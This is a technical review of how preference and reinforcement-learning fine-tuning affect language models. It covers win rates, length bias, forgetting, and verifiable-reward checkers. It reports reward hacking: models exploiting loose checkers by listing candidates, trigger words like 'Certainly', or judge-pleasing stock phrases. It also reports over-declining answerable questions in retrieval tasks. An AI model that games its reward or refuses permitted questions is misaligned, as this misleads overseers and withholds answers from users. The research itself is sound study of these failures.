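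SFT and PPO both made people prefer the answers more. The PPO models ranked first, followed by the SFT models, GPT-3 with the prefix, and plain GPT-3. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85% of the time against plain GPT-3, 71% against GPT-3 with the prefix, and 73% against the SFT model. The 73% figure is the best estimate of what the PPO stage added, although that stage also brought new human data, the rankings used to train the reward model. The PPO stage used about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% of what pretraining GPT-3 had taken. People preferred the answers after PPO even though PPO on its own lowered scores on several public tests.

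### An open replication and a much smaller model

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the summarization study with public models and code. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, four times each with different random seeds, and had GPT-3.5 compare the models' summaries with the human-written ones. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries in nearly 80% of comparisons. Both larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released in 2020.

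Two of the runs at 1 billion parameters earned high rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, because the models had learned to write sentences without spaces between the words. The other results at this size also need some caution, because a GPT-3.5 win rate is an uncertain substitute for human preference, at least for the smallest model. The 1-billion-parameter reward model matched human choices 63% of the time but matched GPT-3.5's choices on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The larger reward models matched GPT-3.5's choices 73% and 77% of the time.

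Huang and colleagues also found that the pretrained model would have chosen most of the tokens in the trained models' summaries. Training mainly changed the beginning and the end, where the pretrained model tends to keep writing. This fits the view that the ability to summarise comes largely from pretraining.

The evidence is much weaker for a model of 125 million parameters. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, trained GPT-Neo on about 7,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow, leaving out any that involved code blocks, links or images. They used users' votes to train two reward models, one that predicted an adjusted vote count and one that learned from pairs of answers. They also trained both on the SFT model's answers as examples of bad answers.

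PPO worked with the first reward model. With the second, GPT-Neo began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences, even though that reward model had picked the better answer in 95% of its validation pairs. This high accuracy may mean little, because most of that reward model's training pairs consisted of a human answer and one from the small model, which are easy to tell apart.

Nearly all of the measured improvement came from SFT. On a scale of 0 to 100, the BLEU score rose from 4.3 to 4.8 after SFT and to 4.9 after PPO, while ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, rose from 18.2 to 19.0 and then fell to 18.8. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters scored 4.6 and 19.1 without this training, so Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk call the small model's results comparable. The overlap scores may be comparable, but nobody compared the models' answers directly.

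The two researchers marked answers to 100 questions as useful or not, but only to test the metrics. They ranked each model's ten answers by each metric and calculated how near the top the first useful answer appeared. After PPO, this score was higher than the original model's under three metrics and lower under three. It should have risen under most metrics if PPO had made useful answers much more common.

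### What each stage adds in newer open models

Developers of open models now combine several kinds of training. *Tülu 3* (2024) set out a widely used order: SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B published a checkpoint from every stage. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses these checkpoints to study how similar the answers become, and separates style from content. A pretrained model needs a few example answers before it will reply properly, so the study prompts it once with the examples' lists and bold type intact and once with that formatting removed.

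Other developers order the stages differently. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT followed by four rounds of reinforcement learning, with mathematics and puzzles first and rewards for chat and style last. The developers intended to build abilities from checkable answers before adjusting the model's conversational style.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) has the clearest figures on what each stage contributes, for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning came directly after SFT and mostly improved reasoning and the ability to follow precise instructions. At 8 billion parameters, it added 5.1 points on ACPBench, a reasoning test, and 5.6 on IFEval, which checks whether answers meet stated requirements. DPO came next and mostly improved conversation, adding 12.1 points on AlpacaEval and 13.9 on Arena-Hard. It also added 13.1 points on software tool-use tests. The 70-billion-parameter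 model gained about three times as much from DPO on the two chat tests.

DPO's gains don't always show up on other kinds of test. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model that its developers made by removing parts of a larger one. SFT brought by far the largest improvement. After that, preference training and GRPO together raised the average on a set of English benchmarks from 66.3 to 66.6, and the Polish average from 62.3 to about 62.5. These benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of whether people would like the answers better.

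Preference training can also fix a specific fault. The models in *Jais 3* (2026), which were built for Arabic, often got stuck repeating themselves after SFT. A short round of preference training cut the average rate of these loops from 13.8% to 1.2%.

### New subjects and less varied answers

People use models on subjects that their preference data never covered. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how well preference tuning carries over to such subjects in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, starting from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. In one experiment, they trained models on Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles as well. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred the Llama model's summaries to human-written ones.

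| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

All three methods improved the news summaries by more than 20 points over SFT, so the preference for the trained model's answers carries over to news. DPO did about as well on news as the other two methods, and far better on Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues stress the 32-point drop between DPO's two results and conclude that it specialises too much in its training domain, but the drop reflects a very high score on Reddit posts more than a low one on news. PPO's poor result on Reddit posts is more surprising, and the researchers attribute it partly to unstable training.

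How much each stage helped also depended on the model. When SFT used both Reddit and news summaries, it barely changed OLMo's results. DPO on Reddit preferences then raised OLMo's win rate from 41.5% to 87.8% on Reddit posts and from 40.4% to 66.9% on news.

Question answering gave a less encouraging result. The researchers trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. The pretrained Llama model already won 61.4% of comparisons with answers that forum users had preferred. It won 60.1% after SFT and 61.5% after DPO, so training on engineers' preferences did not improve the cooking answers. Some answers explained how to roast a turkey in terms of heat and fat. With a second judge, instructed to penalise the wrong kind of expertise, the SFT and DPO win rates were three to four points lower. On both the cooking and engineering questions,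 people agreed with the judge without this instruction 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another.

How well safety training on cybercrime transferred to violence depended on the method. An automatic filter rated 33% of the pretrained Llama model's answers to prompts about violence as safe, and SFT on examples about cybercrime raised this share only slightly. KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad, raised it to about 70% when it used the cybercrime examples without an SFT stage. Most methods raised it above 95% when training used a stronger model's answers to prompts about violence.

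Training on such answers from a stronger model also gave the highest scores on news summaries, but it made the output monotonous. Karouzos and colleagues had the Llama models summarise the same text 16 times and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. When training used the stronger model's summaries as the preferred ones, the score fell below 0.1 for DPO and similar methods but stayed above 0.2 for PPO and GRPO. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed one template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written ones. The judge could not detect this repetition because it compared one summary at a time with a reference.

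SFT sometimes reduces variety more than DPO does. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo 2 models write stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%. Losing variety is a problem for someone who asks for ten story ideas, but someone who wants a news summary may be glad to get the same one every time.

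### How much of the gain is length and style

Trained models tend to write longer answers, and both people and automatic judges often favour long answers. Training may therefore have raised all these win rates by making the answers longer without making them better.

Stiennon and colleagues used their human comparisons to test how much summary length affected the results. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the labeler's choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and their relative lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. With this correction, the PPO models' win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model. The correction may be too strict, since a summary that covers more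 of a post usually needs more words, and coverage had improved most.

In the replication, the PPO models also wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, but GPT-3.5 preferred the PPO summaries at every length. One variant of PPO wrote shorter summaries and won less often. Length explained nearly all of this difference, since the two variants performed about the same when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

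Experiments with question answering and dialogue gave much less favourable results. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with PPO on three datasets: long answers to general questions with human preferences (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange with user votes, and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). They grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The table shows this as a share of the total rise in reward, followed by win rates over the SFT model, judged by simulated annotators.

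| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100; 230 | 203; 257 | 59; 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

For the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward to answers of a set length. Although the formula considers only length, it did about as well on every dataset as the reward model, which was trained on thousands of human judgments.

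The judges responded to more than length, however. On WebGPT, the answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Removing the KL penalty made the length-trained model's answers longer, but they mostly won less often. Singhal and colleagues think the penalty stops the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to add content instead. If they are right, some of the gain from length comes from the added content.

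They also tried to remove the length effect. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens. The shorter answers were about as good as those from standard PPO, winning 49% of direct comparisons. On RLCD, answers produced with the same change won only 41%, and no remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT preference pairs by length lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, which suggests that the model had learned little from the pairs besides length.

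These results are consistent with the summarization studies. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens, supervised the labeling closely and measured human preference, while Singhal and colleagues used noisier public data and mostly measured the reward. Together, the studies suggest that controlling for length can leave anywhere from most of the gain to almost none of it, depending on the task and the quality of the preference data.

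Answer length remains a complication in newer models. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning shortened the average answer on three chat tests from 367 to 253 tokens, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. The large gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also came during DPO, so without a length control one can't tell how much of those gains reflects better content.

Style is harder to control for, because it has no simple measure like a token count. InstructGPT shows how instructions to labelers can shape a model's style. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175-billion-parameter version replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came from their guidelines, which told labelers to reward answers that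 express uncertainty.

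## What happens to reading comprehension and factual knowledge

People may prefer a trained model's answers because the model understands more, or because it presents what it already understood in a form they like. Unlike win rates, tests with known answers can at least partly separate these explanations. Ouyang and colleagues ran the InstructGPT models on a long list of such tests and found that PPO lowered many of the scores. They call this loss of other abilities an alignment tax, and worry that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable models that are not aligned.

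### InstructGPT on public tests

Three of the tests measure reading comprehension. SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, for which the right reply is "Not in background". DROP requires some reasoning with the facts, such as finding the second-largest age group in a paragraph of census percentages. In QuAC, the model answers a series of connected questions about one text. The fourth test, HellaSwag, measures common sense by having the model give the most sensible continuation of a short description.

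The table gives F1 scores for the first three tests and accuracy in percent for HellaSwag. The prompts included a few worked examples. PPO-ptx, in the last column, is a variant explained below.

| Test and model size | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2, 6 billion | 62.3 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| SQuADv2, 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
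| DROP, 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP, 6 billion | 30.1 | 31.0 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| DROP, 175 billion | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, 1.3 billion | 36.0 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| QuAC, 6 billion | 41.8 | 43.1 | 40.6 | 42.4 |
| QuAC, 175 billion | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag, 1.3 billion | 55.0 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| HellaSwag, 6 billion | 67.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
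| HellaSwag, 175 billion | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

After plain PPO, every score was lower than GPT-3's at the same size. The largest model's scores fell the most on all four tests. Its SQuADv2 score fell by 18 points, compared with 11 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT model lost 12 points on SQuADv2. This doesn't establish that SFT did all the damage at this size, because PPO started from different SFT models than those in the table. The models in the table were trained on the example answers for 16 passes, while PPO's starting models were trained for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in.

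The models lost some points because of how they worded their answers, since F1 penalises a correct answer in unexpected words. Without worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With four examples in the prompt, it scored slightly higher than GPT-3. Four examples are very unlikely to have taught the model to read, so SFT had mostly changed how it answered. The PPO model of the same size stayed well below GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 even with examples. PPO may have made it worse at reading, or given it a way of answering that a few examples could not change.

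The best evidence that PPO improves reading comprehension comes from RTE, a yes-or-no test of whether a passage supports a conclusion. Without examples in the prompt, PPO raised accuracy from 56% to 70% at 175 billion parameters and from 62% to 71% at 6 billion, but lowered it from 53% to 48% at 1.3 billion. The test has only 277 questions, and with examples in the prompt, PPO lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy.

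### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

To reduce the tax, Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary pretraining updates to PPO. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, maximises

E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · E[ln π(z)].

The first average is the usual RLHF objective, taken over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The second is taken over passages z from the pretraining data and rewards the model for still predicting such text well. The weight of the second average is γ, and setting γ = 0 gives plain PPO. A value of 27.8 worked at all three model sizes. Adding the pretraining text doubled the training time but hardly changed how much labelers liked the answers.

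With worked examples in the prompt, PPO-ptx recovered most of the lost performance. At 1.3 billion parameters, it regained 10.2 of the 10.8 points lost on SQuADv2 and 2.3 of the 3.8 lost on DROP. It also beat GPT-3 on QuAC and HellaSwag. At 175 billion parameters, it regained all the points lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of those lost on DROP.

Without examples, the small model regained almost nothing on the first two tests. Its SQuADv2 score was 45.5, compared with 45.4 after plain PPO and 52.0 for GPT-3, and its DROP score did not change. The pretraining text seems to have preserved the model's ability to read a passage but not its tendency to give the short answers these tests require.

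A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its normal value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty compares the two policies only on answers to the training prompts, so it probably does little to protect behaviour on other kinds of text.

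### The cost to truthfulness

The smallest InstructGPT model's poor result on TruthfulQA looks different when plain PPO is included in the comparison. The table gives the percentage of answers that specially trained models judged truthful, followed by the percentage they judged both truthful and informative.

| Model size | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2; 19.3 | 32.4; 26.7 | 54.6; 52.4 | 29.7; 28.5 |
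| 6 billion | 22.0; 18.6 | 43.6; 25.3 | 58.6; 57.4 | 47.6; 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 28.4; 25.1 | 51.5; 27.1 | 75.5; 75.2 | 71.2; 68.9 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model was less truthful than GPT-3 by 1.5 percentage points, or about 12 of the 817 questions. Plain PPO had raised truthfulness at this size by 23 points. Adding pretraining text restored the small model's reading scores but cancelled its gain in truthfulness, while the largest model kept most of its gain. The small model may have lost its gain because web text repeats the misconceptions the test covers. It still gave answers that were both truthful and informative more often than GPT-3 did.

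A model can score higher on truthfulness without knowing more facts. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the 6-billion-parameter PPO model gave truthful answers 93% of the time, but only 19% of its answers were also informative.

### A tax on small models and a bonus for large ones

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic compared more model sizes, training seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They first trained each model to match the token probabilities of a 52-billion-parameter model whose prompt contained examples of a helpful assistant, instead of using SFT on human-written answers. Crowdworkers then talked with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, the crowdworkers also tried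 to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on these choices and used the reward models for PPO.

Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the average for the smaller models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They call the loss in the smaller models severe and the improvement in the larger ones an "alignment bonus". They graph the scores for each size but don't list the numbers.

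With worked examples in the prompt, the two largest models did about as well before RLHF as after it, so much of the improvement from RLHF probably came from understanding what kind of answer was expected. TriviaQA, in which the model has to recall a fact and write it down, was the only test on which RLHF did not help the larger models.

The pattern was the same for programming. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF, with almost no code in the human feedback. On HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, the small models got worse and the larger ones improved. But giving the 52-billion-parameter code model a prompt with a few example conversations helped slightly more than RLHF did. The model already had the ability, and RLHF made it easier to bring out.

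On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, RLHF improved the large models, and the improvement grew with size. Bai and colleagues connect this with having instructed crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they don't expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

They warn that researchers who study only small models could draw wrong conclusions about large ones. For mid-sized models, it is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and draw wrong conclusions from larger models. A benchmark gain at 52 billion parameters is weak evidence of what RLHF will do at 1 billion.

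It is also unclear whether size itself caused the pattern. Nearly all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had seen few replies like those of a small model, and training the small models was often unstable. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the difference. They also note that listing the options in multiple-choice questions helped large models and hurt small ones, which can make ability appear to jump with size.

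InstructGPT does not fit the pattern, since plain PPO lowered its largest model's scores the most. Bai and colleagues did not use SQuAD or DROP, which explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. Both teams used HellaSwag without worked examples, and PPO lowered the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 78% to 74%, while RLHF raised the score of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. The two recipes differed in so many ways that a threshold of about 13 billion parameters looks more like a property of one experiment than a general rule.

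### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the tax at a single size, using the open model OpenLLaMA-3B. Before RLHF, they fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT (SFT). For their main experiments, they replaced PPO with repeated best-of-n training. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They measured forgetting against the SFT model, so their results leave out any damage from SFT.

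As the reward rose, scores on SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation kept falling. The average score on a group of multiple-choice tests, which Lin and colleagues label common sense, improved at first and then declined. This group includes RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams, so reading may have suffered less than the SQuAD and DROP scores suggest. However, the group average doesn't show how scores on RACE alone changed.

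The remedy that worked best is very simple. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before RLHF and θ for those after it, the averaged model uses

(1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ,

with α between 0 and 1. A parameter that RLHF moved from 0.10 to 0.20 becomes 0.14 when α is 0.4. This requires no further training, and a developer can try several values of α and keep the model with the best balance between reward and forgetting.

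Every method Lin and colleagues tested traded some reward for less forgetting. At a given level of reward, averaging usually preserved more of the model's abilities than stopping early, using LoRA or penalising changes to the parameters. In tests with PPO, it also beat a stronger KL penalty. Replaying pretraining data, as in PPO-ptx, worked better for reading comprehension, while averaging worked better for common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suspect that replay did worse on those two because the replayed text was too small a sample. Even the largest replay set covered well under 1% of the 1.2 trillion tokens OpenLLaMA had trained on.

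Averaging only the lowest third of the network's layers improved both the reward and the reading scores. Lin and colleagues argue that the lower layers represent basic features of words that many tasks share, so combining two versions gives each task more features to use. Their refined method uses a different α for each part of the network. They also tested averaging on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, and again found a good balance between helpfulness and forgetting. The evidence for better alignment comes from automatic scores, and people did not compare the averaged models' answers.

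### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

The early studies treated forgetting as a side effect of RLHF, but more recent experiments suggest that SFT can cause more of it. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Retaining by Doing*, using instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested it on the other two tasks, on mathematics problems and on two safety tests.

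For SFT, the models imitated correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the change in accuracy on the training task, followed by the average change on the other tests, both in percentage points.

| Model and training task | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2; −27.8 | +18.4; −3.4 |
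| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1; −38.5 | +14.6; +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5; −36.4 | +60.4; +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2; −5.6 | +17.0; −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4; −14.6 | +8.4; −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4; −29.2 | +29.2; +0.3 |

SFT sometimes taught the new task better, but it always caused more forgetting. The amount of forgetting may be partly due to Chen and colleagues' default learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, which was ten times the peak rate that the OLMo 2 developers used for SFT. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate, the model forgot less but also learned less of the new task, even with more training.

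Further experiments tested why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without a KL penalty as with one, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's group comparison learned less but also forgot little in most cases. The remaining difference from SFT is that reinforcement learning trains on answers the model has just written. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it.

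*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), reports a similar result for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and with SFT, using dozens of settings for each, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. As the model learned the new task, its scores on six older tests, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, stayed nearly constant with GRPO but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

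Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference with a small image classifier. The network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd, so there are several right answers. SFT trains the network to copy whichever right answer is in the labels. Reinforcement learning rewards any right answer and mostly strengthens the ones the network already favours, so the network changes less. In this experiment, the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting almost perfectly. When they chose the SFT labels to keep that divergence as small as possible, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

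For the language model, the same relationship with KL divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments, so a low KL divergence is a useful sign that a model has forgotten little, but doesn't guarantee it. Both teams agree that training on the model's own recent answers matters most for limiting forgetting.

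*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, a 2026 theoretical study, gives another reason why good example answers can do harm. In a simple mathematical setup for classification, SFT on correct answers also fits the style of those answers, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on questions the model used to get right. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem when the model starts without a preference between styles. The proof covers only one-token answers, but it shows that a model can forget even when all its training data is correct.

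*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) revisits the idea behind PPO-ptx. Replaying pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, even at high learning rates. Limiting the KL divergence on the replayed text worked better than training the model to predict that text, as PPO-ptx does. A language model can also write text that resembles its pretraining data, which could help developers without access to the original data.

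### Whether small models still pay more

Newer results suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily damage a model with a few billion parameters. Chen and colleagues found little forgetting under GRPO in models as small as 1 billion parameters, a size at which the 2022 studies found clear losses. The newer models were pretrained on far more text than the early ones, which may make their abilities more robust. They had also gone through instruction training before the experiments began, and they were rewarded for correct answers. Any of these differences could explain the improvement.

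Preference rewards can still cause large drops in some abilities. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only on chat prompts, and it became much worse at mathematics even though it was learning from its own recent answers. Training a model on its own recent answers therefore doesn't protect every ability when the reward is for something else.

There is less evidence on reading comprehension. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues used a test like SQuAD or DROP, where the early models lost the most. A direct check would be to train recent models of several sizes on the same human preferences and test them on passages, with and without worked examples, to distinguish a loss of understanding from a change in how the model answers.

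## Rewarding correct and source-based answers

People who compare answers reward a correct one for being correct only when they recognise that it is. If developers already have the right answer, or a document that contains it, they can use software to check the model's answer and turn the result into a reward. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most use GRPO for it.

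### Ways to check an answer and ways to cheat

The simplest reward is an exact-match score, which is 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Developers usually prompt the model to put its final answer in a box or between tags so that software can find it. Exact match rejects correct answers with unexpected wording, so some developers accept any answer that contains the reference. A model can exploit this looser rule by listing several candidates. For example, "Mars has one, two or three moons" would be accepted because it contains "two".

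More elaborate checkers treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal, or run a program against a set of tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of how such checkers go wrong. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Program tests more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones, because the tests can be incomplete.

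When no fixed rule can check an answer, a language model can act as the checker. Such judges tend to accept responses they should reject, and some have approved a response that consisted only of a colon. In one experiment, the judge tended to accept stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

If the answer should come from a retrieved passage, the reward can measure whether the passage supports the answer. A model can then score well by copying sentences that don't answer the question, much as Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models copied their sources. A model that repeats the passage's errors also gets full credit, because the reward measures agreement with the passage rather than truth.

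The passage may not contain the answer, and a developer can reward the model for declining in that case. This encourages the model to decline too often. Suppose the passage lacks the answer for a third of the questions, the model can't tell which ones, and its best guess is right 40% of the time when the passage does contain the answer. Answering is then correct for 27% of all questions, and declining is correct for 33%. If both earn the same reward when correct, the model does best by declining every question.

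A long answer makes many claims, so it cannot be graded by matching it to a single reference string. A developer can split it into claims, check each one against a source, and reward the share that the source supports. However, a model can raise that share by writing less. An answer with three supported claims out of three scores 1, while an answer with 18 out of 20 scores only 0.9, despite having six times as many supported claims. Rewarding the number of supported claims instead encourages the model to add trivial ones. A usable reward for long answers therefore has to measure detail and relevance as well as accuracy.

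### Errors that slow training and errors that ruin it

Suppose a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A right answer then receives an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one receives a, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, the difference is 0.8. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so random errors mostly slow it down as long as the average difference between right and wrong answers stays above zero.

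Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful, even if they are rare at first. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage, because the model didn't learn to use it.

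Even a perfect checker of final answers can reward bad reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines problems that a model sometimes gets right but that training doesn't lastingly improve its performance on. The reasoning behind those right answers was much worse than on other problems and didn't improve during training. The model had apparently used shortcuts that don't work elsewhere, and the reward reinforced them.

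### Answering from documents and declining without them

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for documents related to the question and puts them in the prompt. The model should answer from these documents, or decline if they don't contain the answer. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) tested four small chat models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on four sets of questions and found that they do this unreliably. Qwen 2.5 3B was the best at declining, doing so 75% of the time when the evidence was missing, but it was right only 40% of the time when the documents did contain the answer.

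Rajapakse and de Rijke then trained Llama 3.2 3B with PPO and a reward that adds up four parts:

- **Relevance.** A ranking model with 7 billion parameters scores how relevant the model's written reasoning is to the question, and the software subtracts the score of the most relevant document. The result is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every single document, which should encourage the model to combine several.
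- **Correctness.** A right answer adds a bonus and a wrong one subtracts the same amount, which rises from 3 to 7 during training. When the evidence is missing, the right answer is the fixed code "NO-RES".
- **Format.** The model gains 1 for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags and loses 1 otherwise.
- **General quality.** An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores the output, with a weight of 0.8.

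The training questions came from BeerQA, where answering usually requires facts from more than one document. Rajapakse and de Rijke made some of these questions unanswerable by replacing the relevant documents with distractors, which share words with the question but lack the answer. In other examples they mixed distractors with the relevant documents. The table shows averages, in percent, over BeerQA and three datasets the model had not trained on.

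| | Before training | PPO without relevance reward | PPO with all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined, evidence missing | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Correct answers, relevant documents only | 43.3 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Correct answers, with distractors | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
| Wrongly declined, relevant documents only | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |
| Wrongly declined, with distractors | 17.0 | 46.9 | 36.3 |

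The full reward made the model better at both answering and declining, but it also nearly tripled the share of answerable questions the model declined when given only relevant documents. PPO without the relevance reward declined even more, which explains its higher score when evidence was missing. Rajapakse and de Rijke accept some excess caution in exchange for fewer unsupported answers. That trade-off is reasonable in medicine but less so for a general assistant.

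The gains in correct answers were uneven. When the model was given only relevant documents, accuracy rose from 60% to 75% on BeerQA and from 32% to 61% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, but did not improve on PubMedQA or StrategyQA. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting, because an answer counted only if it was between the right tags. Before training, the model scored 35% on StrategyQA, whose questions all have yes-or-no answers. Random guessing would score about 50%, and the model declined to answer only 9% of these questions, so it probably lost many points to missing tags or extra words. SFT on the same examples might have fixed that with less compute, but the study did not make that comparison.

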